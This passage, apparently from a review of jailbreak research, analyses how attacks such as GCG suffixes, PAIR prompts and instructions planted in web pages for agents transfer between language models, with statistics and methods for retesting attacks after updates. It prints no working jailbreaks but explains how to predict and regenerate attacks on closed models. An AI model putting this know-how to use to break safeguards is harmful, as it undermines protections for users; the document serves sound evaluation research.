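An unsafe reply from a model this small may not be much of a jailbreak. In one printed example of successful transfer, OPT-125M answered a prompt about a bot that posts hate speech by rambling about the bot trying to kill the speaker. The researchers compared the attacks with harmless prompts, which almost never led to unsafe replies. That comparison is right for testing whether the model can serve as an alarm for attacks, but a transfer test would also need the harmful requests without an attack, since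 a tiny model may answer those unsafely as well.

### One set of prompts on 45 models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger targets in *JailBound*. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B to write a jailbreak around a given harmful request. They then optimised the result on another version of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, by adding a 20-token prefix and altering the tokens of the request, leaving the rest of the prompt as written. The prompts therefore mix ordinary language with optimised tokens, so their results can't settle whether readable text transfers better.

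The researchers replayed the prompts on 45 other models, with 169 prompts in each test. They had optimised each starting prompt twice, using one search that favoured versions whose attack score changed little under small alterations and another that favoured versions whose score changed a lot. The table averages the results for the two versions, then averages across the models in each family.

| Target family | Models tested | Average success | Lowest to highest model |
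|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 20.8% | 17.5% to 24.2% |
| GPT | 3 | 32.9% | 29.5% to 36.3% |
| Llama | 4 | 35.4% | 24.0% to 50.2% |
| Gemma | 5 | 38.2% | 32.4% to 43.9% |
| Gemini | 3 | 41.0% | 36.2% to 47.5% |
| Mistral | 4 | 43.7% | 33.4% to 55.8% |
| Qwen, the source family | 10 | 47.6% | 35.5% to 60.6% |
| Vicuna | 3 | 61.8% | 58.7% to 64.8% |
| OpenChat | 2 | 65.5% | 63.2% to 67.7% |

The attacks succeeded more often on Vicuna and OpenChat than on other Qwen models, so belonging to the source model's family was not the main factor. With 169 prompts, a success rate near 20% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points, so the differences among the three Claude models may be due to chance. The gap between Claude and Gemini is too large for that. Wu and colleagues point out that filters around the commercial models might account for some of the gap, and their experiment can't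 separate a filter's effect from the model's.

The average success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 20.8%, which happens to match the average for its family. It is the average of 16.1% for one version of the prompts and 25.5% for the other. Someone who tried both versions would succeed on between 25.5% and 41.6% of the requests, depending on how many requests succeed with both.

Wu and colleagues call these figures transfer success rates, but they include prompts that failed on the source model. The version that did better on Sonnet succeeded only 48.4% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Counting only the prompts that worked on Qwen, the transfer rate to Sonnet could be as high as 53% if they produced every success on Sonnet, or zero if they produced none.

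To judge how much optimisation helped, we also need to know how well the prompts worked without it. Wu and colleagues report that the starting prompts succeeded between 5.8% and 42.8% of the time on the open models, before any optimisation on a target model. On Llama-3.1-8B, optimising the prompts on Qwen raised success from 21.4% to 34.1% for one version and 48.3% for the other. On GLM-4-9B, the starting prompts succeeded 34.5% of the time and the optimised versions 29.2% and 37.8%, so optimisation made little difference or even reduced success. There is no such baseline for the commercial models, so we can't tell whether the success on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from the model-written text or from the added tokens.

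On OpenChat-3.6-8B, prompts optimised on Qwen succeeded 57.4% and 78.0% of the time, but prompts optimised on OpenChat itself succeeded only 31.8% and 17.4% of the time. These results need to be replicated, because an attack fitted to a model would normally work at least as well on that model as one fitted to a different model. Another concern is that the optimisation changed the wording of the request and the judge saw only the reply, so an unsafe reply might have counted as a success even if it didn't answer the original request.

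### How to read a transfer matrix

JailBound's transfer results cover a single source model, so they fill only one row of a transfer matrix. The other rows are needed because a transfer rate depends on both the source and the target. Suppose an evaluator sends the same 400 prompts to models A, B and C. Twenty succeed on A, 80 on B and 180 on C. Sixteen succeed on both A and B, 18 on both A and C, and 72 on both B and C. Dividing each overlap by the number of successes on the source model gives the following matrix.

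| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (20 successes) | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| B (80 successes) | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| C (180 successes) | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| *All 400 prompts* | *5%* | *20%* | *45%* |

Each row shows how often the attacks that broke one model work on the others. Attacks that broke A usually work on the other two, while attacks that broke C seldom work on A. Each column shows how often attacks from different sources work on one target. The diagonal shows the results of rerunning prompts on the model they originally broke, and it is 100% here only because the example assumes that a prompt gives the same result every time.

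Published matrices often omit the bottom row, which gives the whole set's success rate on each model, but the other rows are hard to interpret without it. Attacks from B succeed on C 90% of the time, compared with 45% for the whole set, so success on B helps to predict success on C. If the whole set also succeeded on C 90% of the time, the result for attacks from B would show only that C is vulnerable to nearly every attack.

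The row averages aren't directly comparable because each covers a different set of targets. For example, C's average includes A, the hardest target, but A's own average doesn't. Transfer rates are also less reliable when few attacks succeeded on the source model. In tests by Feng and colleagues, FlipAttack succeeded on only about nine of the 520 AdvBench requests with Qwen2.5-3B, so its 11.1% transfer rate to GPT-4.1-mini probably represents a single success.

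The label "source" can also be misleading. Feng and colleagues built the Crescendo messages by holding conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, then used Qwen to select the ones that worked on Qwen. Crescendo's transfer rate from Qwen to GPT-4.1-mini was 78.6%, but the attacks had been developed on GPT-4.1-mini in the first place. The rate from Qwen to Llama, which was not used to develop them, was 55.1%.

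### From robust models to weaker ones

In the invented matrix, attacks that break the most resistant model usually work on the others, and the reverse is rare. The same pattern appears in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites for a user. Korgul, Yang and colleagues hid persuasive instructions in copies of six popular websites, then ran all 630 combinations of 18 ordinary tasks and 35 templates on six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

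Thirteen percent of the attacks worked on GPT-5, and 43% worked on DeepSeek-R1. Those that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, and on DeepSeek-R1 88.8% of the time. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred to other models only 39.1% of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks that work on the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that work on weaker ones.

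The asymmetry on its own is weak evidence for that conclusion. When two models receive the same prompts, the number that work on both is the same in either direction. If S stands for a model's number of successes and T for the transfer rate, then

T(A to B) × S(A) = T(B to A) × S(B),

and therefore

T(A to B) / T(B to A) = S(B) / S(A).

If any attacks succeed on both models, the model on which fewer attacks succeed will always have the higher transfer rate as a source, even if the two models' weaknesses are unrelated. More than three times as many attacks succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 as on GPT-5, so the rate from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 had to be more than three times the reverse rate. The reverse rate works out to a little over a quarter.

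Comparing each transfer rate with chance is more informative. If success on one model were unrelated to success on another, the transfer rate would equal the target's overall success rate. The models' overall success rates also set an upper limit on transfer, because DeepSeek-R1's many successes can't all carry over to a model on which only a few attacks worked.

| Source in TRAP | Average if successes were unrelated | Observed average | Highest possible average |
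|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 82.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 39.1% | 50% |

GPT-5's attacks worked on other models three times as often as expected by chance, so the successes overlap heavily. DeepSeek-R1's average transfer rate looks low only when compared with GPT-5's. So few attacks worked on the other models that its average could not have exceeded about 50%, even if the successes had overlapped as much as possible.

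Overall success rates are an imperfect measure of robustness here. Only 17% of the attacks worked on Llama 4 Maverick, but it also completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks when there was no attack, so some of its apparent resistance may have been an inability to use the website. An attack on an agent may also succeed without overcoming any training to refuse, as in the tests by Hofer and colleagues.

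A public competition in 2026 produced similar results, again with agents. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on other models at rates between 44% and 81%. With so few attacks, one success changes a rate by over two percentage points. As with TRAP, the rates are meaningful only when compared with how often the whole set of attacks succeeded on the same targets. People wrote these attacks, so the results don't show how well automatically generated ones transfer.

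### Nested weaknesses or a harder filter

Even an overlap well above chance has two possible explanations. The models' weaknesses may be nested, so that the weaker models have all of the robust model's flaws and others of their own. Alternatively, the robust model may block all but the strongest prompts, which tend to work on most models for reasons unrelated to the robust model's particular flaws.

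Either explanation could produce the invented matrix exactly. For the filter explanation, suppose 100 of the 400 prompts are strong and 300 are ordinary. Strong prompts work on A 20% of the time, on B 80% and on C 90%, and among these prompts the result on one model is unrelated to the result on another. Ordinary prompts never work on A or B, but work on C 30% of the time. The totals are 20 successes on A, 80 on B and 90 + 90 = 180 on C. The overlaps are 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 for A and B, 100 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 for A and C, and 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 for B and C. Every cell matches, even though A shares no specific weakness with B or C.

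To tell the explanations apart, an evaluator has to compare prompts that are equally strong. In the filter version, 18 of the 20 strong prompts that broke A also work on C (90%), as do 72 of the 80 strong prompts that failed on A (also 90%). Once a prompt's strength is known, whether it broke A doesn't help predict whether it works on C. If A and C instead shared a specific weakness and all 400 prompts were equally strong, the same matrix would mean that 18 of the 20 prompts that broke A work on C (90%), compared with 162 of the other 380 (43%), and matching prompts by strength would not remove this gap.

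She can estimate each prompt's strength by sending it several times to a group of models outside the pair. She then compares prompts with similar scores, written for the same request if possible, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. A small remaining gap doesn't prove a shared weakness, because her estimates will contain errors and the prompts that broke A may still be slightly stronger than their matches. A large gap that persists as she adds models and replies would be much better evidence.

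The TRAP results would allow a rough version of this test without any new runs. Researchers could count how many of the four models other than GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each attack broke, then compare attacks with the same count. If the ones that broke GPT-5 still broke DeepSeek-R1 more often, a harder filter would be a less likely explanation. The comparison should also be limited to attacks with the same kind of planted element, because buttons worked more than three times as often as links, and that difference alone could produce some of the overlap between the models.

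When a program searches for attacks on each source model separately, the search itself may filter the prompts. PAIR, for example, stops once its judge accepts a reply, so it may stop at the first mediocre prompt on a weak model but have to keep searching for a better one on a robust model. The two sources then contribute prompts of different quality, and the equation above no longer applies because the models didn't receive the same set. Before comparing the two directions of transfer, the evaluator should retest each prompt on its source model and compare only prompts with similar success rates on models outside the pair.

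## Why some attacks transfer and others do not

Comparing prompts of equal strength can show that two models share a weakness, but not what that weakness is. Researchers have looked for it in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Their explanations lead to different predictions for untested models.

| Explanation | An attack should work on an untested target if | What an evaluator has to measure |
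|---|---|---|
| Shared representations | The two models represent text in similar ways and the attack is strong on the source | Both models' activations on harmless prompts, and the attack's strength on the source |
| Movement away from refusal | The attack moves the target's activations far enough from those typical of refused requests | The target's activations with and without the attack |
| Overfitting to the source | The attack doesn't depend on details peculiar to the source | How much the attack's effect changes from one model to another |

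### Models with similar representations

Angell and colleagues tested whether similar models have the same weaknesses, in a study that has also circulated under the title *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model, about two million in all. One reply per prompt would have been unreliable, because for nearly a fifth of the prompts the ten replies received both the lowest and the highest possible scores.

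To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the last token of each, about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. For every prompt, they then found the 100 others with the closest activations, its "nearest neighbours". Two models are similar if they mostly give the same prompts the same neighbours:

similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either model).

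Suppose we compare two models on four prompts, two asking for recipes (bread and soup) and two about programming (sorting a list and fixing a bug). Each prompt is linked to its one nearest neighbour. In model A, the two recipe prompts are linked to each other, and so are the two programming prompts. Model B has the same links, except that the bug prompt's nearest neighbour is soup. The models share three of five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. In the study, few pairs of models scored above 0.5, the score for two models that share two-thirds of their links.

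The prompts are harmless, so the measure does not depend on how either model refuses. It also works for models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, because it only compares lists of neighbours.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on the source, measured by its average score, predicted success on the target. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success was stronger than every failure. For example, if two prompts with source strengths of 0.9 and 0.6 succeed on the target and three with strengths of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 fail, they form six success-failure pairs. The success is stronger in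 five of the six, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it will transfer, not how many prompts transfer. If only 1% of prompts work on the target but nearly all of those were among the strongest on the source, the AUROC will still be close to 1.

Pairs of highly similar models never had a low AUROC in this study, while dissimilar pairs ranged from low to high. High similarity therefore seems to make source strength a useful guide, but source strength can also be useful when models are dissimilar. One likely reason is that some jailbreak methods work on almost any model and others on almost none, which would raise the AUROC even if the two models shared no particular weakness.

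The relation looked tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues suggest that it strengthens with size. But there were only six such models, and three of them were versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The six models form 15 pairs, too few to separate the effect of size from that of family. The paper's full set of 380 pairs counts each pair in both directions. Similarity is the same either way and the researchers averaged the two AUROCs, so there are only 190 distinct results. The researchers also chose the layer for measuring similarity because it predicted transfer best, so the relation may be weaker in a new set of models.

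Models from one family may have had similar safety training as well as similar representations, and either could explain why the same jailbreaks work on them. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. The models' representations became more similar and jailbreaks transferred better between them, which is evidence that similar representations are a cause of transfer. But the training may have changed other things too, so the experiment doesn't show that the neighbour measure captures exactly the similarity that makes jailbreaks transfer.

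In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, jailbreaks transferred almost as well between models trained on different mixtures of data as between models trained on the same mixture. The study covers 150 models trained on 25 mixtures. For 24 of the mixtures, the researchers selected the tenth of prompts to which one model was most vulnerable, then divided a second model's average vulnerability to those prompts by the first model's in a fresh set of replies. The ratio averaged 0.931 for two models trained on the same mixture and 0.918 for models trained on different ones.

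Much of this overlap came from templates and requests that tend to work on any model. After the researchers removed those effects, the correlation between two models' vulnerabilities fell to 0.421 for models trained on the same data mixture and 0.365 for models trained on different mixtures, so even the latter evidently shared some weaknesses. The 150 models also resembled a version of OLMo 2 that the research institute Ai2 had released outside the experiment. Their corrected correlations with it averaged 0.636 but ranged from 0.443 to 0.704, so the choice of source model still mattered.

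### Movement away from refusal

Similarity between two models says nothing about what an attack does inside either of them. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at this directly, using a "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues had described in 2024. To find it, researchers average a model's activations over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

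r = (average activation for harmful prompts) − (average activation for harmless prompts).

Adding r to the activations for a harmless prompt can make the model refuse, and subtracting it from those for a harmful prompt makes refusal less likely. Let a(p) be the activation for a request p and a(p + s) the activation after someone appends the suffix s. Ball and colleagues calculated three quantities:

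refusal connectivity = a(p) · r

suffix push = a(p) · r − a(p + s) · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of a(p + s) − a(p) that is at right angles to r.

The dot is the inner product, which is large when an activation points strongly in the direction r. Refusal connectivity describes the request without the suffix. The suffix push measures how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal, and the orthogonal shift measures how far it moves the activation in directions perpendicular to r. For example, in a made-up two-dimensional model with r = (1, 0), a suffix that changes the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5) has a push of 3 and an orthogonal shift of 4.

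The researchers used four small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. For each model, they took 100 harmful requests from *JailbreakBench* and ran GCG 100 times per request with different random seeds, which produced 10,000 suffixes. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 results per model. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests on one model. They tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 results in each direction.

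To compare the factors, they fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds of success = constant + b₁ × connectivity + b₂ × push + b₃ × shift + interactions + request effect + suffix effect.

The last two terms account for some requests being easier than others and some suffixes being more effective for reasons that the three factors don't capture. Without these terms, the 990,000 results would count as independent evidence, although many of them share a request or a suffix. The researchers put the factors on a common scale, so each coefficient shows the effect of raising one factor by one standard deviation while the others are at their averages.

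| | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the factors | 68.8% | 49.5% | 59.2% | 19.4% | 35.4% |

The suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. On Qwen, the regression puts the chance of success at about 3% for an average suffix and request, and at 39% if only the push is raised to one standard deviation above average. On Llama 3.2, a more resistant model, the same increase only raises the chance from 0.14% to 0.41%.

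The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When considered alone, a larger shift correlated with more success on all four models, but the shift's coefficient turned negative for Vicuna and Llama 2 once the regression included the other factors. A suffix that greatly changes the activation probably tends to move it both away from refusal and in other directions, so the two effects are hard to separate.

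Push and connectivity also overlap, since a(p) · r appears in both formulas. For a given push, a request with higher connectivity keeps a stronger refusal signal after the suffix is added. The coefficients for the two factors may therefore largely reflect one quantity, a(p + s) · r, which measures that remaining signal.

How closely two requests resemble each other in meaning mattered much less. Ball and colleagues calculated this semantic similarity both from the models' own activations and from a separate text-comparison model. It never explained more than 4.8% of the variation, although every coefficient was statistically significant, as even tiny effects can be with 990,000 results. (This is similarity between two requests. Angell and colleagues measured similarity between two models, so the findings don't contradict each other.)

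The factors had much the same effects for suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen as for Qwen's own suffixes. None of them was significant for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, probably because almost no attack succeeded. These results are weak evidence that the same mechanism governs transfer between models generally, because they cover one pair of small models and were informative in only one direction.

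Ball and colleagues also altered the wording of requests and what the search optimised, to test whether these factors affected the success rate. The results were in the expected direction, which supports a causal role, but rewording had only weak effects, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. For the altered searches, they compared the best of several settings with a single unaltered search, which would favour the altered version even if the change had no effect.

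### Intent recognition and overfitting

A suffix may push the source model far from refusal but barely move the target. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain this in terms of "intent perception" in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*. In their account, the attack draws the source model's attention away from the words that reveal a harmful purpose. It diverts the target's attention less, so the target recognises the purpose and refuses.

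They appended an unfinished sentence about the intent of the prompt, then removed parts of the prompt one at a time and recorded how much the model's prediction for the missing word changed. The larger the change, the more "perceived importance" a part has. In an example about bomb-making, a GCG suffix found on Llama-2-7B accounted for 63% of the perceived importance on that model but 35% on Llama-2-13B. For a PAIR prompt, the share of importance held by the text around the request fell from 67% to 43%.

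These figures show that the added text had less influence on the target, but they are weaker evidence that the target recognised the harmful purpose. With the GCG suffix attached, the word "bomb" had 12% of the importance on Llama-2-13B, slightly less than "how" and "to". All five words of the request had a larger share than on the source because the suffix had a smaller one. If the larger model had focused on the harmful words again, their shares should have risen more than those of the other words.

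Lin and colleagues attribute the suffix's loss of influence to overfitting, in which a search can exploit interactions between tokens that depend on the source model's exact parameters. As evidence, they report that swapping the two halves of the GCG suffix reduced its importance from 63% to 40% on the source model itself. Swapping the text before and after the PAIR request reduced its share from 67% to 49%. These results show that word order matters, but they don't establish overfitting as the reason, since rearranging an ordinary instruction could also spoil it on every model.

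A broader comparison over the AdvBench requests fits their account better. They summed every token's change in importance between the two models, and the total was 28% lower for PAIR than for GCG, even though the PAIR prompt in their example was much longer. Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, repeats this analysis, so it adds no independent support. The thesis also reports a more extreme case, in which images optimised to jailbreak models that accept pictures hardly transferred at all and could fail even on another checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of the same model.

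In Zou and colleagues' search, success on commercial models rose during the first half, as the loss fell steeply, and declined in the second, as the loss levelled off. The decline may be an example of overfitting, but this was a single search, and the success rate can rise and fall by chance as the suffix changes.

*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a related result for transfer between requests on Mistral-7B. Suffixes that still had a high loss at the end of the search worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, more often than those with a lower loss. The suffixes were made for different requests, however, which may explain some of the difference. In a second test, success on eight other requests rose from 30% after 10 search steps to 36% after 500. Most of the transfer appeared within the first 10 steps, and further optimisation didn't reduce it, whereas it seemed to in the experiment by Zou and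 colleagues.

Some suffixes in the study by Ball and colleagues failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. *AnchorRep* likewise found that suffixes often worked better across categories of request than within one. Because a search can produce a suffix that generalizes without working on its original request, overfitting can't fully explain which suffixes transfer.

### Do the explanations conflict?

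Lin and colleagues also replayed GCG and PAIR attacks from Llama-2-7B on six other models. The table gives the attacks' success rates on AdvBench requests, where any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 67.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% |
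| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% |

Differences in how well the target models resist attacks must be part of the reason GCG's results were uneven. Lin and colleagues take the unevenness as a sign of overfitting, but a suffix that depended only on the fine details of Llama-2-7B, the source model, should have failed on Vicuna and Mistral as well. Similarity between models in the same family can't explain the results either, because the suffixes almost never worked on the larger version of Llama-2.

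PAIR's more even results fit the idea that readable text depends less on one model, but the researchers ran PAIR without its usual judge and used a loose definition of success. Replies to its prompts had average scores of only 1.5 to 2.4 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Replies to GCG's prompts averaged about 3.2 on Vicuna and Mistral, so GCG's optimised suffixes transferred better to those two models by both success rate and harmfulness.

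A simple sketch shows how all three explanations could be partly right. Suppose a model refuses whenever the refusal signal that remains after the attack is above a threshold:

(signal from the bare request) − (push from the attack) > threshold.

Suppose every model refuses a request when its refusal signal is above 2. On the source model, the signal starts at 5 and the suffix lowers it by 4, to 1, so the model complies. Because the suffix is partly overfitted to the source model, it lowers the signal by only 2 on two other models. On the first, the signal also starts at 5, so it falls to 3 and the model refuses. On the second, it starts at 3.5, so it falls to 1.5 and the model complies. The suffix loses half its effect on both models but fails only on the one with the stronger initial refusal signal.

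In this sketch, overfitting reduces the push on the target, similar representations help preserve it, and the strength of the target's refusal determines how much push the attack needs. The sketch would also explain why attacks transfer better from robust models to weaker ones, which *SoK* attributes to weaker safeguards in the target. None of the studies tested the sketch, and a single threshold is surely too simple for a real model, as the effects of the orthogonal shift suggest.

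The explanations conflict on whether an attack that is stronger on the source model should transfer better. Angell and colleagues found that it usually does, but overfitting implies that a search can keep improving an attack on the source model while making it worse on others. Part of the conflict arises because Angell and colleagues used a fixed collection of prompts, most of which were not produced by a search on the source model, so there was little opportunity for overfitting. The studies also measured strength differently. Angell and colleagues measured the average quality of the replies, while Zou and colleagues tracked the loss, which can fall without the replies improving.

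Researchers could test for overfitting by saving the suffix at several stages of many searches and measuring its average score on the source and target models with fresh replies. If the source score kept rising while the target score fell, in most searches and by more than chance would explain, that would be good evidence of overfitting. If both scores levelled off together, the search would just have stopped making progress.

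### Predictions for closed models

Evaluators can't see the activations of most commercial models, so they can't calculate how similar those activations are to a source model's or measure how far a suffix pushes them. Even with access, measuring the push would be of limited use for predicting whether an attack will work, because it requires running the target model with the attack attached. The evaluator could then just let the model finish its reply and judge the result.

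Someone who knows which open model a product is built on can better predict which jailbreaks will work on it. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained simple classifiers on a public model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to fine-tuned (further trained) versions of that model, then tested them on a version not used to train the classifiers. For models derived from Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy levelled off at about 75% or higher from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards.

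Before relying on a classifier that predicts from activations whether an attack will succeed, an evaluator should compare it with a rule that always predicts failure. The more often attacks fail, the more accurate that rule is. If 75% of attacks fail on a target, it will be right 75% of the time without using activations.

When a closed model's origin is unknown, the evidence for whether an attack will transfer to it is the attack's strength on the source model and whatever the developer has disclosed about training. Strength alone isn't dependable, since how well it predicted transfer varied widely among the dissimilar models in the study by Angell and colleagues. Known links between models, such as the one between Vicuna and ChatGPT, can suggest where an attack will transfer better, but not how much better.

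The choice of requests adds further uncertainty. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded against GPT-4 on 27.2% of AdvBench requests but 87.0% of MaliciousInstruct requests. They don't subtract the requests GPT-4 answers without an attack, which may be many of those in MaliciousInstruct. A prediction made for one set of requests may therefore not hold for another.

Filters outside the model complicate matters again, because none of the three explanations covers them. If a service has a filter on incoming prompts, then

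success rate = (share of attacks that pass the filter) × (success rate among those that pass).

Suppose an evaluator correctly predicts that a model will comply with 60% of the attacks that reach it, but a filter blocks four-fifths of her attacks first. She will measure a success rate of 12%. She might conclude that the model doesn't share the source model's weakness, when most of the attacks never reached it. A filter on the model's replies could produce the same figure.

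The explanations may also fit newer models less well. Ball and colleagues studied models with at most about 13 billion parameters, trained to refuse by conventional methods. A model trained like GPT-5 to give safe partial answers may not separate refusing from complying as clearly, so a single refusal direction might predict its behaviour poorly.

A small trial is therefore a better basis for prediction than any of the explanations alone. The evaluator can send a random sample of her stored attacks to the closed model, along with the bare requests, and check whether attacks that are stronger on the source model are more likely to succeed on the closed one. The sample needs to include a reasonable number of successes. If only three attacks out of 50 work, the AUROC depends on the source strengths of those three, and another sample could give a very different value.

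## Retesting attacks after a model is updated

Test results for a closed model apply to one version, which the provider may replace within months. If old attacks fail on the new version, that is only weak evidence that it is more robust. The evaluator also has to search for new attacks on it, and needs the old version for comparison.

### Testing both versions on the same day

Suppose the provider releases a new snapshot while the old one is still available. The evaluator has already run a procedure such as PAIR on the old snapshot and stored one prompt for each of 200 harmful requests. She now runs three tests on each snapshot: she sends the bare requests, replays the stored prompts, and runs the procedure again to find new ones. She keeps the judge, settings, number of replies, attacker model and search budget the same throughout. She alternates between the snapshots so that a temporary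 fault affects both sets of results. After each search, she sends the selected prompt once more and counts only the new reply, because the prompt was selected for having already succeeded.

The results below are invented.

| Test | Old snapshot | New snapshot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare requests | 6/200 = 3% | 4/200 = 2% | −1 point |
| Replay | 120/200 = 60% | 24/200 = 12% | −48 points |
| Regeneration | 124/200 = 62% | 110/200 = 55% | −7 points |

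Rerunning the procedure on the new model still finds a working prompt for more than half of the requests, even though the success rate of the stored prompts falls by four-fifths. Most of that fall therefore comes from the stored prompts losing their effect, and anyone with the program can generate new ones. An evaluator who only replayed the stored prompts might overestimate how much safer the new model is.

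The 7-point drop in the success rate after regeneration might be due to a small gain in robustness, or to chance. If the two runs had used separate samples of 200 requests, the 95% interval would run from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 17. Because both runs used the same requests, she can compare them pair by pair. If the attack succeeded for 94 requests on both snapshots, 30 only on the old one and 16 only on the new one, the interval narrows to a fall of between 0.4 and 13.6 points, which is weak evidence of a real gain in robustness. This calculation assumes a separate search for each request, as in PAIR. With a universal suffix, one search serves all 200 requests, so she would need several searches on each snapshot to measure how much the result varies by chance.

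Success rates measured with a fixed query budget can also miss a gain in robustness. PAIR might succeed equally often on the old and new snapshots but need six queries per success on the old one and eighteen on the new one. The number of queries before each success is therefore worth recording.

She can also run the new prompts on the old snapshot. If they work about equally well there, they probably exploit weaknesses that the update left in place. If they mostly fail, the update may have introduced new weaknesses.

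### What can make a stored attack fail

Developers can retrain a model, but they can also change what surrounds it, and some failures have nothing to do with the developer.

| Cause | What the results look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The attack fails on the new snapshot only, and the model words its refusals in various ways | For an open model, run both sets of weights on one computer without filters |
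| Filter on prompts | The service returns an error or the same stock reply, often very quickly | Put a harmless question into the attack's template and see whether it still fails |
| Filter on replies | Replies stop midway, or a stock message replaces them | Use the template with a harmless question, which should now work |
| Changed system prompt | The chat product and the programming interface give different results | Send the attack to one snapshot with and without the system prompt |
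| Renamed endpoint | Results under a general model name change overnight, while dated snapshots stay the same | Test the general name and the dated snapshots side by side |
| Chance, after selecting past successes | The attack also fails on the old snapshot | Replay it on the old snapshot several times |

None of these checks is conclusive on its own. For example, if a template fails even with a harmless question, a filter may have blocked it, or the developer may have trained the model to refuse that template.

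Testing both snapshots on the same day cancels out anything that affects both, which helps to isolate the change in the model but also hides the effect of a new filter placed in front of both versions. The evaluator can look for such a filter by comparing today's replay on the old snapshot with an earlier replay on the same snapshot. Suppose the stored prompts succeeded on the old snapshot 60% of the time last spring, and today they succeed 35% of the time on the old snapshot and 12% on the new one. The 25-point drop on the old snapshot must come from chance, the systems around the model or the evaluator's own set-up. The difference between the two snapshots is the remaining 23 points.

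Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AutoDAN, give evidence on two of these causes in *Robustness Over Time*. To isolate the effect of retraining, they used no filter or system prompt and trained an open Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 examples meant to improve its safety. The retrained model resisted GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP better than before, but it got worse at three of the ordinary classification tasks they tried.

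In their other test, they sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same classification questions every week from late January 2024, some with wording altered to mislead the model. GPT-3.5's results shifted between 12 and 19 February because, according to OpenAI's release notes, the name gpt-3.5-turbo had moved from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one on 16 February. Accuracy fell on some tasks and rose on another, so an evaluator who uses such questions to detect updates should watch for changes in either direction. Because the weekly tests included no jailbreaks, they are a cheap and harmless way to notice that a model has changed.

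### When the old snapshot is gone

Once the provider retires the old snapshot, the evaluator can't run the half of these tests that need it. If she knows only that each stored prompt once succeeded, she would report a loss of 88 points, whereas replaying the prompts on both versions on the same day would have shown a loss of 48. If she has also switched to a better attacker model, she can't find out whether it would have done better on the old version too.

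Before a model snapshot is retired, a researcher should replay every stored prompt on it several times, run the attack search with a few different seeds, and save all the replies so that a later judge can grade them. Keeping an open model with unchanged weights as a control also helps. If attacks on it still succeed at the old rate two years later, changes in the researcher's software or judge probably didn't cause a drop in success on other models.

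### Handwritten prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

The best-known case of jailbreaks failing after an update involves human-written prompts. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. It tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar jailbreaks, and 129 from smaller groups, on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of replies that answered the question.

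| Snapshot | Bare questions | 55 main prompts, average | Most effective of the 55 | 129 other prompts, average | Most effective of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100.0 |
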